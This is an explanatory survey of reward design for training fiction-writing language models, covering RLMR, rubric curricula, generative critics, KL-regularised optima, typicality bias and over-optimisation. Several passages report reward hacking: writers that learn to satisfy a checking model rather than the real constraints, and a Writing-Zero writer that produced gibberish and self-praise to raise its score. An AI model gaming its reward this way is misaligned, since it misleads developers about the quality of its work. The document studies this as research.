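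A positive advantage makes every token of that story more probable, and a negative one makes them all less probable. PPO, an older method, trains a separate network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves computation. GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and it often includes the KL penalty.

Suppose four stories for one prompt score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Training reinforces the first story strongly and the second slightly.

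The advantages depend only on differences in score within the group. Four equally bad stories all get advantages of zero, so they contribute nothing to the writer's training. Scores of 0.660, 0.652, 0.648 and 0.640 would give the same four advantages as before, even though the scores are nearly equal. *Rubric Curriculum RL* uses a version without the division, so such small differences have little effect.

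### When the best story breaks the word limit

Now suppose the first story breaks a word limit in the prompt. In RLMR, Liao and colleagues put every story through a yes-or-no check of the user's constraints. They then subtract a penalty δ from the stories that fail, large enough to put all of them below the group average:

δ ≥ (n × v + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of stories, k is the number that fail, v is the highest reward among those that fail, and S is the sum of all the original rewards. The developer chooses γ, the minimum distance between a failing story's reward and the new average. Liao and colleagues illustrate the method with γ = 1 on a scale of about ten points, so we can use 0.1 here. The smallest allowed penalty is then (3.6 + 0.4 − 2.6) / 3, or about 0.47.

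| Story | Original reward | Advantage without the check | Adjusted reward | Advantage with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (breaks the limit) | 0.9 | +1.39 | 0.43 | −0.82 |
| Second | 0.7 | +0.28 | 0.70 | +1.36 |
| Third | 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.60 | +0.54 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | −1.39 | 0.40 | −1.09 |

Training now reinforces the second story most and reinforces the third instead of discouraging it. The fourth obeyed the limit but still has the lowest advantage, because its writing is weak and RLMR doesn't compensate for that.

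A simpler method averages each reward with a 1 for passing the check or a 0 for failing it. That would also work in this example, because the first story would drop to 0.45 against a group average of 0.70. It works less well when most of the group fails. If the first three stories all broke the limit, the averaged rewards would be 0.45, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.70. The first story's reward would equal the group average, so training would no longer discourage it. RLMR would still give all three a negative advantage, but the fourth story, the dullest of the group, would get +1.69, and the writer would learn mainly from it.

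Liao and colleagues don't count words with a program. They prompt Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, to turn each request into a checklist and verify every item, and a story passes only if it satisfies all of them. The check therefore rests on no new human judgments, while the quality score comes from their reward model built on 200,000 human-labelled pairs. They compared several rewards on a model with 32 billion parameters:

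| Reward used in training | WritingBench (score) | WriteEval (win rate) | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Reward model only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Plain average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The first two benchmarks measure writing quality, and versions of Claude grade both. The other two measure how well a model follows instructions. When the reward came from the reward model alone, answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and broke more instructions.

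IFEval is the most independent test here, because a program can check its instructions, such as word counts and required keywords. Training on the constraint check alone raised the ComplexBench score by nine points but slightly lowered the IFEval score. The writer may have learned to satisfy the checking model instead of the constraints, though the results could also differ because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of instruction. Satisfying only the checking model is the obvious way to exploit such a check, and a developer could prevent much of it by having a program count the words.

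Part of RLMR's lead comes from filtering rather than the penalty. Liao and colleagues discard groups whose stories all score very high, all score very low, or all fail the check. Without this filtering, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench, only 0.21 above plain averaging.

When people compared outputs for 200 prompts, RLMR beat the reward-model-only version 45.5% of the time and plain averaging 33.5% of the time. Ties were possible, so RLMR may still have won more often than it lost. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which doesn't appear in the results section.

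### Grading against a rubric

A rubric can replace the learned score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) has a judge model read the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric, then return a number between 0 and 1. Any human input comes through the criteria, and the judge is often larger than the model being trained.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* tried this approach on fiction as a baseline, using Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve. The trained model repeated phrases more often, and stray symbols appeared in some stories. In one story, the phrase "had covered small-town oddities for", describing a reporter, was followed by a string of underscores and punctuation instead of a number of years.

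The researchers made two changes. The first was to replace the absolute grade with comparisons. The writer produces eight stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of the untrained model compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven it beats, so a story that beats five gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

The second change was to introduce the 13 criteria gradually, one every 100 training steps, starting with whether the story follows the prompt and ending with originality. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones split the rest equally. When the fifth criterion is added, it counts for 50% and the first four for 12.5% each. The researchers chose the interval because, when they trained models on single criteria, performance on the chosen criterion kept improving but the overall quality of the stories peaked at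 around 100 steps and then declined.

They also give a mathematical reason for judging criteria separately. If a judge weighs 13 criteria equally in one verdict, the verdict carries about 1/169 as much information about any one of them as a separate comparison would. This assumes that the judge is equally sensitive in both cases and that neither comparison is lopsided. The writer still receives a single number, half of which comes from the newest criterion.

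The method needs no human judgments apart from the list of criteria, and the base model generated the 200 training prompts. But it needs many comparisons. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so each prompt requires 364 verdicts when all 13 criteria are active.

Three professionals each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. They did not compare the new method with the ordinary rubric method, so the evidence that the new method is better comes from model judges. On a benchmark called FictionBench, GPT-5.2 preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's 73.9% of the time. The figure was 57.5% for the ordinary rubric, 69.6% for comparisons without the gradual schedule, and 55.7% for the schedule without comparisons.

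Most of the gain therefore seems to come from comparing stories. An evaluation run uses only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, so the difference between 69.6% and 73.9% could easily be chance. The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter either, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one. For health questions, though, absolute grades worked nearly as well as comparisons. The researchers suggest this is because a judge can more easily verify whether an answer lists a drug's side effects than whether a story has a clear plot.

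The finished stories were graded on much the same criteria as the training reward used. GPT-5.2's instructions list coherence, plot, originality and following the prompt, which are all among the reward's 13 criteria, and the human annotators' form is similar. Another benchmark's rubric also covers flowery language and gratuitous metaphor, which the training rubric doesn't mention. When Claude 4.5 Opus graded stories one at a time against that benchmark's rubric, the average score fell from 40.8 to 40.0, although Claude preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

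A writer can exploit a rubric by supplying the most visible sign of each criterion. Two of the 13 criteria reward sensory detail, and adding more of it may win a comparison even when the scene would be better with less. In a sample from the trained model, fabrics "shimmered like liquid silver" and one group of people had eyes "sharp as shards of glass". Training may not be the cause, since the untrained model's version has similar imagery, including a voice that is "a blade of steel". But nothing in the rubric discourages such imagery.

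Spangher and colleagues found that even a good rubric leaves out part of what readers respond to. One approach is to fit the rubric to the judgments of human experts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Meta, uses reinforcement learning with such rubrics to improve the text that models write. It mainly aims to help AI research agents communicate with people, which is a different task from writing fiction.

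A rubric aligned with experts has a better basis than one researcher's list of criteria. But a model trained to write with that rubric could still learn the surface features of expert prose without the experts' judgment, much as an early reward model by Xia and colleagues learned to recognize whether a human wrote a story instead of whether the story was good.

### A critique before the verdict

A generative reward model can adapt its criteria to each request. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues train a critic that reads two answers to the same prompt, generates principles suited to the task, writes a critique, and scores each answer from 0 to 10.

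The critic needs two texts to compare, so for each prompt, the method picks one of the writer's own answers from the group at random as a temporary reference and compares the others with it. An answer that scores higher than the reference gets +1, and any other answer gets −1. The method uses these numbers directly as the advantages.

In our example without the word limit, suppose the critic ranks the stories in the same order as before. If the third story is the reference, the first and second both get +1, even though the first is much better. If the fourth is the reference, the third also gets +1. The effect of choosing the reference at random evens out over many prompts. The method also skips a prompt when too many answers get the same verdict, which means 13 or more out of 16.

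The human input is an in-house set of about 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them about writing. Jia and colleagues kept roughly 10,000 of the writing pairs, using a standard reward model to select those with a clear winner. For 500 pairs, they also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write example critiques, and kept only those where its verdict matched the human choice whichever response came first. They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it scored the human-preferred response higher.

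The finished critic isn't very accurate. It matched human choices on 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs in two Chinese writing tests, while a standard reward model trained on the full preference set reached 64.7% and 62.8%. Yet training with the critic improved writing more, raising the score of a model with no fine-tuning from 1.23 to 3.84 on an in-house test, compared with 2.83 for training with the standard reward model.

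*Rubric Curriculum RL* includes a formula that helps explain how a weak judge can still be useful. Suppose the judge picks the better of two stories with the same probability q for every pair. The expected gain in quality from letting it choose is

gain = average difference in quality × (q − 0.5)

If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 57.5% of the time, the gain is 0.015. Small, idealised training updates improve the writer in proportion to this gain, so a judge only slightly better than chance can still help. By the same formula, a judge that is right 64.7% of the time should help about twice as much. But the judge's accuracy depends on the texts it compares, and these change as the writer trains. If the writer drifts towards stories that the judge overrates, accuracy can fall below 50%, and further training then makes the writing worse.

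Something like this happened to the writer trained with the standard reward model. Early in training, some of its answers turned into gibberish. It also spent 22% of its average output explaining how good its answer was, compared with under 5% for the writer trained with the critic. It still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest of any model in the comparison, but Jia and colleagues crossed out the score as a likely result of reward hacking.

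The experiment doesn't show that writing a critique caused the improvement, because the two writers also differed in how training turned scores into advantages. The in-house test also has a weakness, because its grader is another reward model, which the same team trained on human preferences for the test prompts. The grader agreed well with human judgments on those prompts, but it isn't a substitute for independent readers.

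People judged only a second model, Writing-R1, which started from a fine-tuned version. On 166 prompts, they rated its answer better than the starting model's 47 times and worse 13 times, with 106 ties. Against a version trained with the standard reward model, it had 28 wins, 18 losses and 120 ties. If raters were equally likely to prefer either model, the 46 comparisons that weren't ties would split at least that unevenly nearly one time in five.

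Comparing siblings also can't penalise a flaw they all share. If every story in the group ends with the same tidy moral, for example, none of them scores lower for it. The comparisons in *Rubric Curriculum RL* have the same limitation.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, another paper from Alibaba, provide a cleaner test of the critic. They report that professional screenwriters compared over 4,000 pairs of stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasons for the choices, and the researchers kept about 1,400 cases where its verdict was right in both orders. They then trained the critic further on the remaining pairs and on pairs where several language models agreed. (An appendix attributes the preference data mainly to language models, so the share of human judgment is unclear.)

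On 500 pairs judged by screenwriters, the critic was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a standard reward model of the same size and 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet without special training. In *LitBench*, by contrast, learning to write out reasons made a reward model less accurate. The source of the reasons may matter, because Li and colleagues discarded any that led to the wrong verdict.

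They trained a large model on excerpts from published novels, then with the critic, again using a random sibling as the reference. Annotators compared the results on 300 new prompts:

| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Model trained with a standard reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

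The second row has the same problem as Writing-Zero, because the training procedures differed too. But Li and colleagues also trained a writer with the standard reward model and otherwise the same procedure, and the writer trained with the critic beat it in 62.7% of comparisons. This is the best evidence here that a critic can make a better reward. It is limited because the standard model was barely better than chance, and because we don't know who the annotators were or whether they share the tastes of the screenwriters whose choices trained the critic.

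### Features of a good answer

The methods so far all have a model judge each new story. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes RLVRR, a reward that ordinary programs can compute during training. GPT-4o-mini first writes up to three reference answers for each prompt. It then lists the key points that an answer should cover, picks short keywords for each point from the reference, and writes small programs to check features such as length and formatting.

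The content score for a key point compares the order of the keywords in the two texts:

content score = longest run of keywords in the same order / length of the longer keyword list

The keywords in the run don't have to be next to each other. Suppose the reference story mentions a key, a coat, a station and a letter, in that order, and a new story mentions the key, the letter and then the coat. At most two keywords appear in the same order in both stories, so the score is 2/4. Repeated mentions stay in the list, so a story that mentioned the key ten times before the coat, the station and the letter would score only 4/13. The final reward is the average of the style score and the content score, which is taken over all the key points.

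This is a real verifier and adds almost no computing time, but it verifies only resemblance to GPT-4o-mini's answer. A story with a better plot and different objects could score zero for content, and a few dull sentences with the four nouns in the right order would get full marks.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on general instructions, mathematics, code and knowledge, but used no benchmark devoted to creative writing. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the method averaged 31.1 across five tests of open-ended answers, compared with 28.8 when trained with a standard reward model and 28.3 when trained with GPT-4o-mini grading against a rubric. Ordinary fine-tuning on ten times as many examples averaged 30.5 and beat the method on two of the five tests. GPT-4.1-mini graded one of the tests, and it may favour answers that resemble those of a closely related model.

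For fiction, the style checks are probably more useful than the keywords. A developer could use the checks to enforce a sonnet's fourteen lines or a required length without penalising an unexpected story.

### How much of this is verifiable

Jia and colleagues claim that their critic turns subjective assessments into "reliable, verifiable rewards". In the strict sense of the term, very little of this work qualifies:

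| Method | What a program checks | What a model judges |
|---|---|---|
| RLMR, by Liao and colleagues | Nothing about the story | Quality and constraints |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | Nothing about the story | Every comparison on every criterion |
| Writing-Zero, by Jia and colleagues | Whether the critic agrees with recorded choices, while the critic is in training | Which of two answers is better |
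| *Rewarding Creativity* | The same | Which of two stories is better |
| RLVRR, by Jiang and colleagues | Keywords, length and formatting | Which features to check, chosen in advance |

In Writing-Zero, only the critic's training is verifiable. A program can check whether the critic chose the same text as a person did, but not whether the person chose well or whether the critic is right about a story nobody has read. The writing model then gets +1 or −1, as it would for an arithmetic problem, but this score is only the critic's opinion and doesn't show how uncertain the critic was.

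The claim is more reasonable as a description of the training procedure. A model can learn from +1 and −1 in much the same way whether they come from a proof checker or a critic, and a developer can combine both kinds of reward in one run. But a mathematics model that gets more +1s is usually solving more problems, whereas a writing model may get them by writing better stories or by producing more of what the critic overrates.

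To tell which, a developer needs a grader that played no part in the reward. *Aligning Autoresearch* uses one in a different setting, where an AI agent designs tests meant to be hard for certain models. The agent could cheat by making tasks that only those models fail, so the researchers also run the tests on other models and never show the agent those results. When training a writer, the equivalent is a panel of readers whose verdicts never enter the reward and who aren't given the training rubric to score with.

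## Optimising the writer: why familiar and showy prose wins

Independent readers can tell a developer that a writer model has got worse, but may not be able to explain why. The developer can derive part of the explanation mathematically, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known solution.

### The objective and its solution

Training looks for the writer that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

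Here π is the writer, which gives every text y a probability π(y), and π_ref is the reference model. The developer chooses β (beta), which sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over texts the writer produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the writer produces more texts that the reference model would rarely write.

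Suppose only two stories are possible for a prompt, and the reference model writes each of them half the time. Story A has a reward of 0.3, story B has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

| Share of A and B | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward − 0.1 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.240 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.285 | 0.495 | 0.236 |
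| 100% and 0% | 0.300 | 0.693 | 0.231 |

Going from an even split to 95–5 nearly doubles the average reward and adds only 0.05 to the penalty. Dropping story B completely would raise the reward by another 0.015 but the penalty by another 0.020, so the best writer still produces story B about one time in twenty.

For any number of texts, the best possible writer is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

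where r(y) is the reward for text y, and Z is the total of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A text's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a one-line proof. If we substitute π* into the definition of the KL divergence and rearrange, we get

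β × KL(π ‖ π*) = β × ln Z − (average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref))

The left side is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. So no writer can score above β × ln Z on the objective, and only π* reaches it. In the example, β × ln Z is 0.236, the figure in the third row of the table.

The formula describes a perfectly trained writer, but real training often stops earlier. The formula also applies outside reinforcement learning. DPO, which trains the writer directly on preference pairs, is derived from the same solution, so a developer who uses it is aiming at the same kind of writer.

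### Small preferences become near-certainties

The ratio between two texts' probabilities doesn't depend on Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

For the two stories above, the exponential is exp(0.3 / 0.1), or about 20, which gives the split of 95 to 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.3 means that about 57% of readers prefer story A. Optimisation therefore turns a slight preference among readers into a writer that produces story A about 95% of the time.

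The three stories used earlier to explain the Bradley–Terry model show the same effect. The safe story scored 0.41 higher than the experimental and lyrical ones, although only 20% of readers liked it best. If the reference model wrote all three equally often, a model trained with β = 0.1 would write the safe story about 97% of the time, compared with only 43% for β = 1.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a more extreme example using β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two initially equally likely texts more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. They conclude that the optimal solution to the training objective often lacks variety (mode collapse), so a better training algorithm would only reach that solution more reliably.

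A value of β means little unless you know the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GRPO divides rewards by their group's standard deviation, so the effective β changes from one group of stories to the next.

The pressure towards a single story comes from maximising the average reward. If one story scores even slightly higher than the rest, any mixture has a lower average than that story alone. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to disagree, concluding that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every text the reference model could write keeps a probability above zero, but no reader will ever see a story with a probability of 1 in 10⁴³.

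Another form of the penalty is gentler. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's texts instead of the writer's, so it charges the writer heavily for abandoning anything the reference model writes often. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its solution too:

π*(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For our two stories, this gives a split of about 86 to 14 instead of 95 to 5. With β = 0.001, story B would still appear about one time in 600, whereas the ordinary penalty would make it practically impossible. But the writer would still produce story A almost every time. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO may have been using an estimate of the forward version by accident.

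### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a better reward model wouldn't solve the problem, at least if the writer is supposed to reflect the range of readers' preferences. In their simplest case, with no KL penalty, a writer that maximises the reward always gives the answer that 51% of people prefer, even if the reward model records exactly that the other 49% prefer a different one.

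With the penalty, the result also depends on the reference model's habits. Suppose 60% of readers prefer an experimental story to a familiar one, and the reward model gets this exactly right, with a gap of 0.41. But the reference model writes the familiar story nine times as often. The solution depends heavily on β:

| β | Familiar story | Experimental story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.18 | about 50% | about 50% |
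| 0.1 | 13% | 87% |

At β = 1, the trained model mostly writes the story that the reference model was more likely to produce, even though readers prefer the other one. At β = 0.1, it writes the readers' favourite much more than 60% of the time. A β of about 0.16 would reproduce the readers' 60–40 split, but another pair of stories would need a different value, so no single setting matches readers' preferences on every prompt.

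Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme version, in which the writer almost entirely disregards a minority preference. They trace it to an uneven reference model. When they generated two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B, the reference model nearly always gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more balanced. They suggest that length is part of the reason, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Stories of equal length can also differ greatly in probability. If the tokens of one 500-token story are on average 5% more probable than those of another, the whole story is about 40 billion times as probable.

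This comparison probably overstates the problem for readers. They care whether the writer still produces experimental stories at all, not which slight variation of a story they get. A kind of story can be common even though each example of it is extremely improbable, so the worked examples here make more sense if each "story" is a family of similar stories, with their probabilities added together.

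It is also debatable whether a writer should match readers' preferences this way. As with the safe story, always writing what the majority prefers makes sense for a single unknown reader, but it makes less sense for a model that writes for the same readers repeatedly, or for millions of readers who will see one another's stories.

When two texts have equal rewards, the formula keeps their original odds at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues tried a very simple example, training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to output a random 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the untrained model favoured.

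The formula can't fully explain this result. It predicts that the mix of 1s and 2s would stay where it started, so unless the untrained model was already extremely lopsided, training went past the formula's solution. Chance probably contributes, since a number that happens to come up more often in early batches gets reinforced more often. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, which applies to pass-or-fail rewards. The ideal writer would keep the reference model's full variety and drop only the answers that fail, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. With a small β, training then favours a distribution the network can represent, such as one concentrated on a few answers that nearly always pass. This is a qualitative prediction, but if it holds for fiction, a strict check for a word limit could reduce the variety of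 the stories as well as their length.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

The reference model's habits affect the writer through the KL penalty, and they can also affect it through the reward if raters like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and connect it with several findings in psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge a text as truer and better when it is easy to process. They also scrutinise material less when it fits what they already expect.

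Zhang and colleagues model the bias by splitting the reward in two:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln π_ref(y)

The first part is the text's real quality, and the second is a bonus for familiarity. (They also include a noise term that doesn't affect the comparison between texts.) They measure familiarity by the probability a pretrained model gives the text, because such a model has learned what is common in a lot of writing. α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. With α = 0.5, a text that is four times as probable as an equally good one gets a bonus about 0.69 larger (0.5 × ln 4), so raters would choose it two times in three.

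If we put this reward into the solution, the familiarity bonus becomes another power of the reference probability:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With no bias, the exponent is 1 and equally good texts keep their original odds. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. Suppose the reference model starts a story in four equally good ways. The percentages, like the values of α and β, are only illustrative:

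| Opening | Reference model | Relative weight after the sixth power | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 4,096 | 84% |
| Second | 30% | 729 | 15% |
| Third | 20% | 64 | 1% |
| Fourth | 10% | 1 | 0.02% |

The fourth opening goes from one story in ten to about one in 5,000, although it is as good as the others.

An unfamiliar opening can still win by being better, but the bias increases how much better it has to be. Without the bias, the fourth opening would need a quality advantage of about 0.14 to appear as often as the first, which means readers judging on quality alone would prefer it 53% of the time. With the bias, it needs an advantage of about 0.83, and those readers would have to prefer it 70% of the time.

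Zhang and colleagues print examples that look like this kind of collapse. When they asked a model for a story about a bear, all three of the answers they show began with "The old bear ambled through". In each one, the bear had walked the same path for fifteen or twenty years. Five requests for a joke about cars produced the same joke about a flat tyre and a fork in the road. These examples show how narrow the output can be, but they don't show what caused it, and the researchers chose them to illustrate the problem. (Their remedy is to ask the model for several answers with probabilities.)

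Familiar forms can persist even when a user asks for something else. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, mentions models that would not write unrhymed poems. Rhyme is easy to recognise and signals that a text is a poem, so raters may well have rewarded it, but this is a guess.

### The evidence for typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a pretrained model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured probability with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. An association this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

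The cause of the association is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in organisation, relevance or completeness, and a pretrained model may give the better one a higher probability because well-made text is more common than muddled text in its training data. If so, raters who preferred the more probable answer were partly rewarding quality. The test also can't distinguish liking a text because it is familiar from liking it because it reads smoothly. The difference matters to developers, who often want smooth prose but don't want to reward overused story ideas.

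The estimate is also on a different scale from the formula, which uses the probability of the whole text, while the test used the average log-probability per token. For a 200-token answer, a per-token α of 0.57 corresponds to a whole-text α of only about 0.003. With β = 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.03, which is hardly any sharpening. With β = 0.001, it would be nearly 4. So the test supports the existence of a bias, but it doesn't show that the exponent of 6 in the worked example is realistic.

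Helpfulness ratings of chatbot answers may not carry over to fiction either. Of the readers described earlier, those who praised prose that "flows well" fit the theory. The MFA-trained writers, who preferred human excerpts to imitations from prompted models, may have a weaker bias towards typical text, or even the opposite bias. The relevant α is that of the people whose judgments trained the reward model.

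A better experiment would vary the familiarity of a story and keep the rest as constant as possible. For example, an editor could write two versions of a scene, one with a stock image and one with a fresh image of the same length and clarity, and experts could confirm that the two were equally well made. If ordinary raters then preferred the version with the stock image, quality would be a much less plausible explanation.

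### When the score rises and the stories get worse

Typicality bias can arise even when the reward model has correctly learned what raters chose. Reward models also make mistakes, and the same exponential factor magnifies them. Suppose half of the reference model's stories are plain and half are ornate. Readers would give the plain ones 1.0 on average and the ornate ones 0.7, but the reward model gives them 1.0 and 1.2. With β = 0.1, the solution makes 88% of the stories ornate. The average reward rises from 1.10 to 1.18, while the average score readers would give falls from 0.85 to 0.74.

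This is over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score after real quality has stopped improving. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Testing a writer on people at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised writers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the large model's score with

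score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe. The KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It didn't let the writer reach a higher real score at the same distance from the reference model.

Gao and colleagues used general instructions, the models of their time, and a large reward model in place of human judgment. More recent writing projects show similar signs, for example in the single-criterion runs in *Rubric Curriculum RL* and the gibberish and self-praise in Writing-Zero, but none has measured the whole curve with human readers.

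A developer can avoid the worst of over-optimisation by stopping training at the right moment, and a perfect reward model would remove it, but neither measure would remove preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues point out that the training target is itself biased, so stopping early only keeps the writer further from it.

### Striking images that wear thin

Readers have complained that trained models write showy prose, whereas we would expect plain prose if familiar writing always won. In a post called "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", the blogger nostalgebraist analysed the fiction of DeepSeek's R1 and objected to its constant use of "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that catch the reader's attention immediately. The term comes from the poet Allen Ginsberg.

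Scott Alexander's essay *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) collects examples from R1 and from an experimental OpenAI model trained for fiction. In one, a jar of a boy's laughter shatters, leaving the sound "pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". In another, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet and she finds it coiled under the kitchen table. Either image might work well in a story that used it once. Alexander thinks one of the OpenAI model's sentences basically makes sense, but that such lines become grating when they appear every few sentences.

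Another critic, who writes as Coagulopath, says the images also come from a small stock of 20 or 30 generic ones, such as shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats. Other habits include joining something abstract to something physical, and correcting one description with another ("not thing x, but thing y"). Coagulopath adds that asking R1 for a new version of a story hardly helps, because it rearranges the same material. These observations come from attentive readers who chose their own examples, and nobody seems to have counted how often the habits occur.

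Alexander suggests this happens because both models were "likely" trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with raters who had little training in judging fiction. A writer with limited ability, under strong pressure to impress such raters, would learn a few tricks that are easy to produce and seem literary at first glance. He compares this with a Kenyan writer's essay about the English composition papers in Kenya's primary-school examination. Pupils memorised "wow words" and learned to make characters stride purposefully or trudge wearily instead of walking, because the examiners rewarded vocabulary.

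This account of the models' training is conjecture. DeepSeek used learned preferences in the last stage of training R1, but that doesn't show that raters rewarded these images or that the raters were inexperienced. OpenAI's training method for its fiction model is unknown. In a comment on the justismills newsletter, Coagulopath suspected that OpenAI had reused R1's published recipe, because R1 gave him nearly the same story when he entered the same prompt. Shared training data could also explain the similarity, and he notes himself that nearly every language model learns from text written by ChatGPT. Alexander's description of R1 as a small model is also doubtful, since it has 671 billion parameters, though it uses only about 37 billion for each token.

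Mathematically, a weak penalty could let such a style take over even if it starts out rare, whoever the raters were, provided that the reward model scores it highly enough. Suppose only 1% of the reference model's stories are full of striking images. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.46 is enough to raise their share to half, which corresponds to 61% of raters preferring them to plain stories. An advantage of 1 would raise their share to more than 99%.

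The reward also doesn't account for repetition between stories. A rater who compares two stories sees an image such as an uncoiling shadow once and may enjoy it. The reward model learns that the image wins comparisons, and training adds up the rewards of individual stories regardless of how many use it. A regular user sees the image many times and may dislike the stories as a result, even if the rater's preference was sincere.

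This is more or less what Alexander means by bad taste: overusing the easiest tricks, which nearly everyone likes at first. People with long experience of an art form have met these tricks too often to enjoy them. But he doesn't assume that the experienced audience is right. His small children love bright colours and a song about a train, and he doubts that sophisticated people get more pleasure from their art than his daughter gets from the song. Someone who reads only one R1 story a year might like it very much.

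### Whether the result is "safe and average"

Many of the ideas in machine-written prose are safe, but its sentences are much showier than average, so people who describe it as "safe and average", as they often do, are only partly right. For example, the bear is old and wise, the man still in the building turns out to be a suspect, and the story about grief has empty kitchens. But the model puts a metaphor in nearly every line, while ordinary published fiction contains plenty of sentences in which someone opens a door or answers a question.

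The two symptoms can appear in the same paragraph. An image of a whispering shadow is striking compared with the plain sentence it replaces, but most readers and most models have encountered it before, so it can earn a reward for both surprise and familiarity. An original image is riskier, because a rater who reads quickly may not understand it.

In one small experiment, a model's wording became more varied while the content of its answers became slightly more alike. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary GRPO on prompts from real chatbot conversations, using a Skywork reward model, and tested it on a set of creative questions. After training, the variety of word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.50, while the variety of meanings, measured by comparing numerical summaries of the answers, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The number of distinctly different answers stayed at about four.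 The model was very small and the test wasn't limited to stories, so this is only weak evidence of what happens in a large model trained on fiction.

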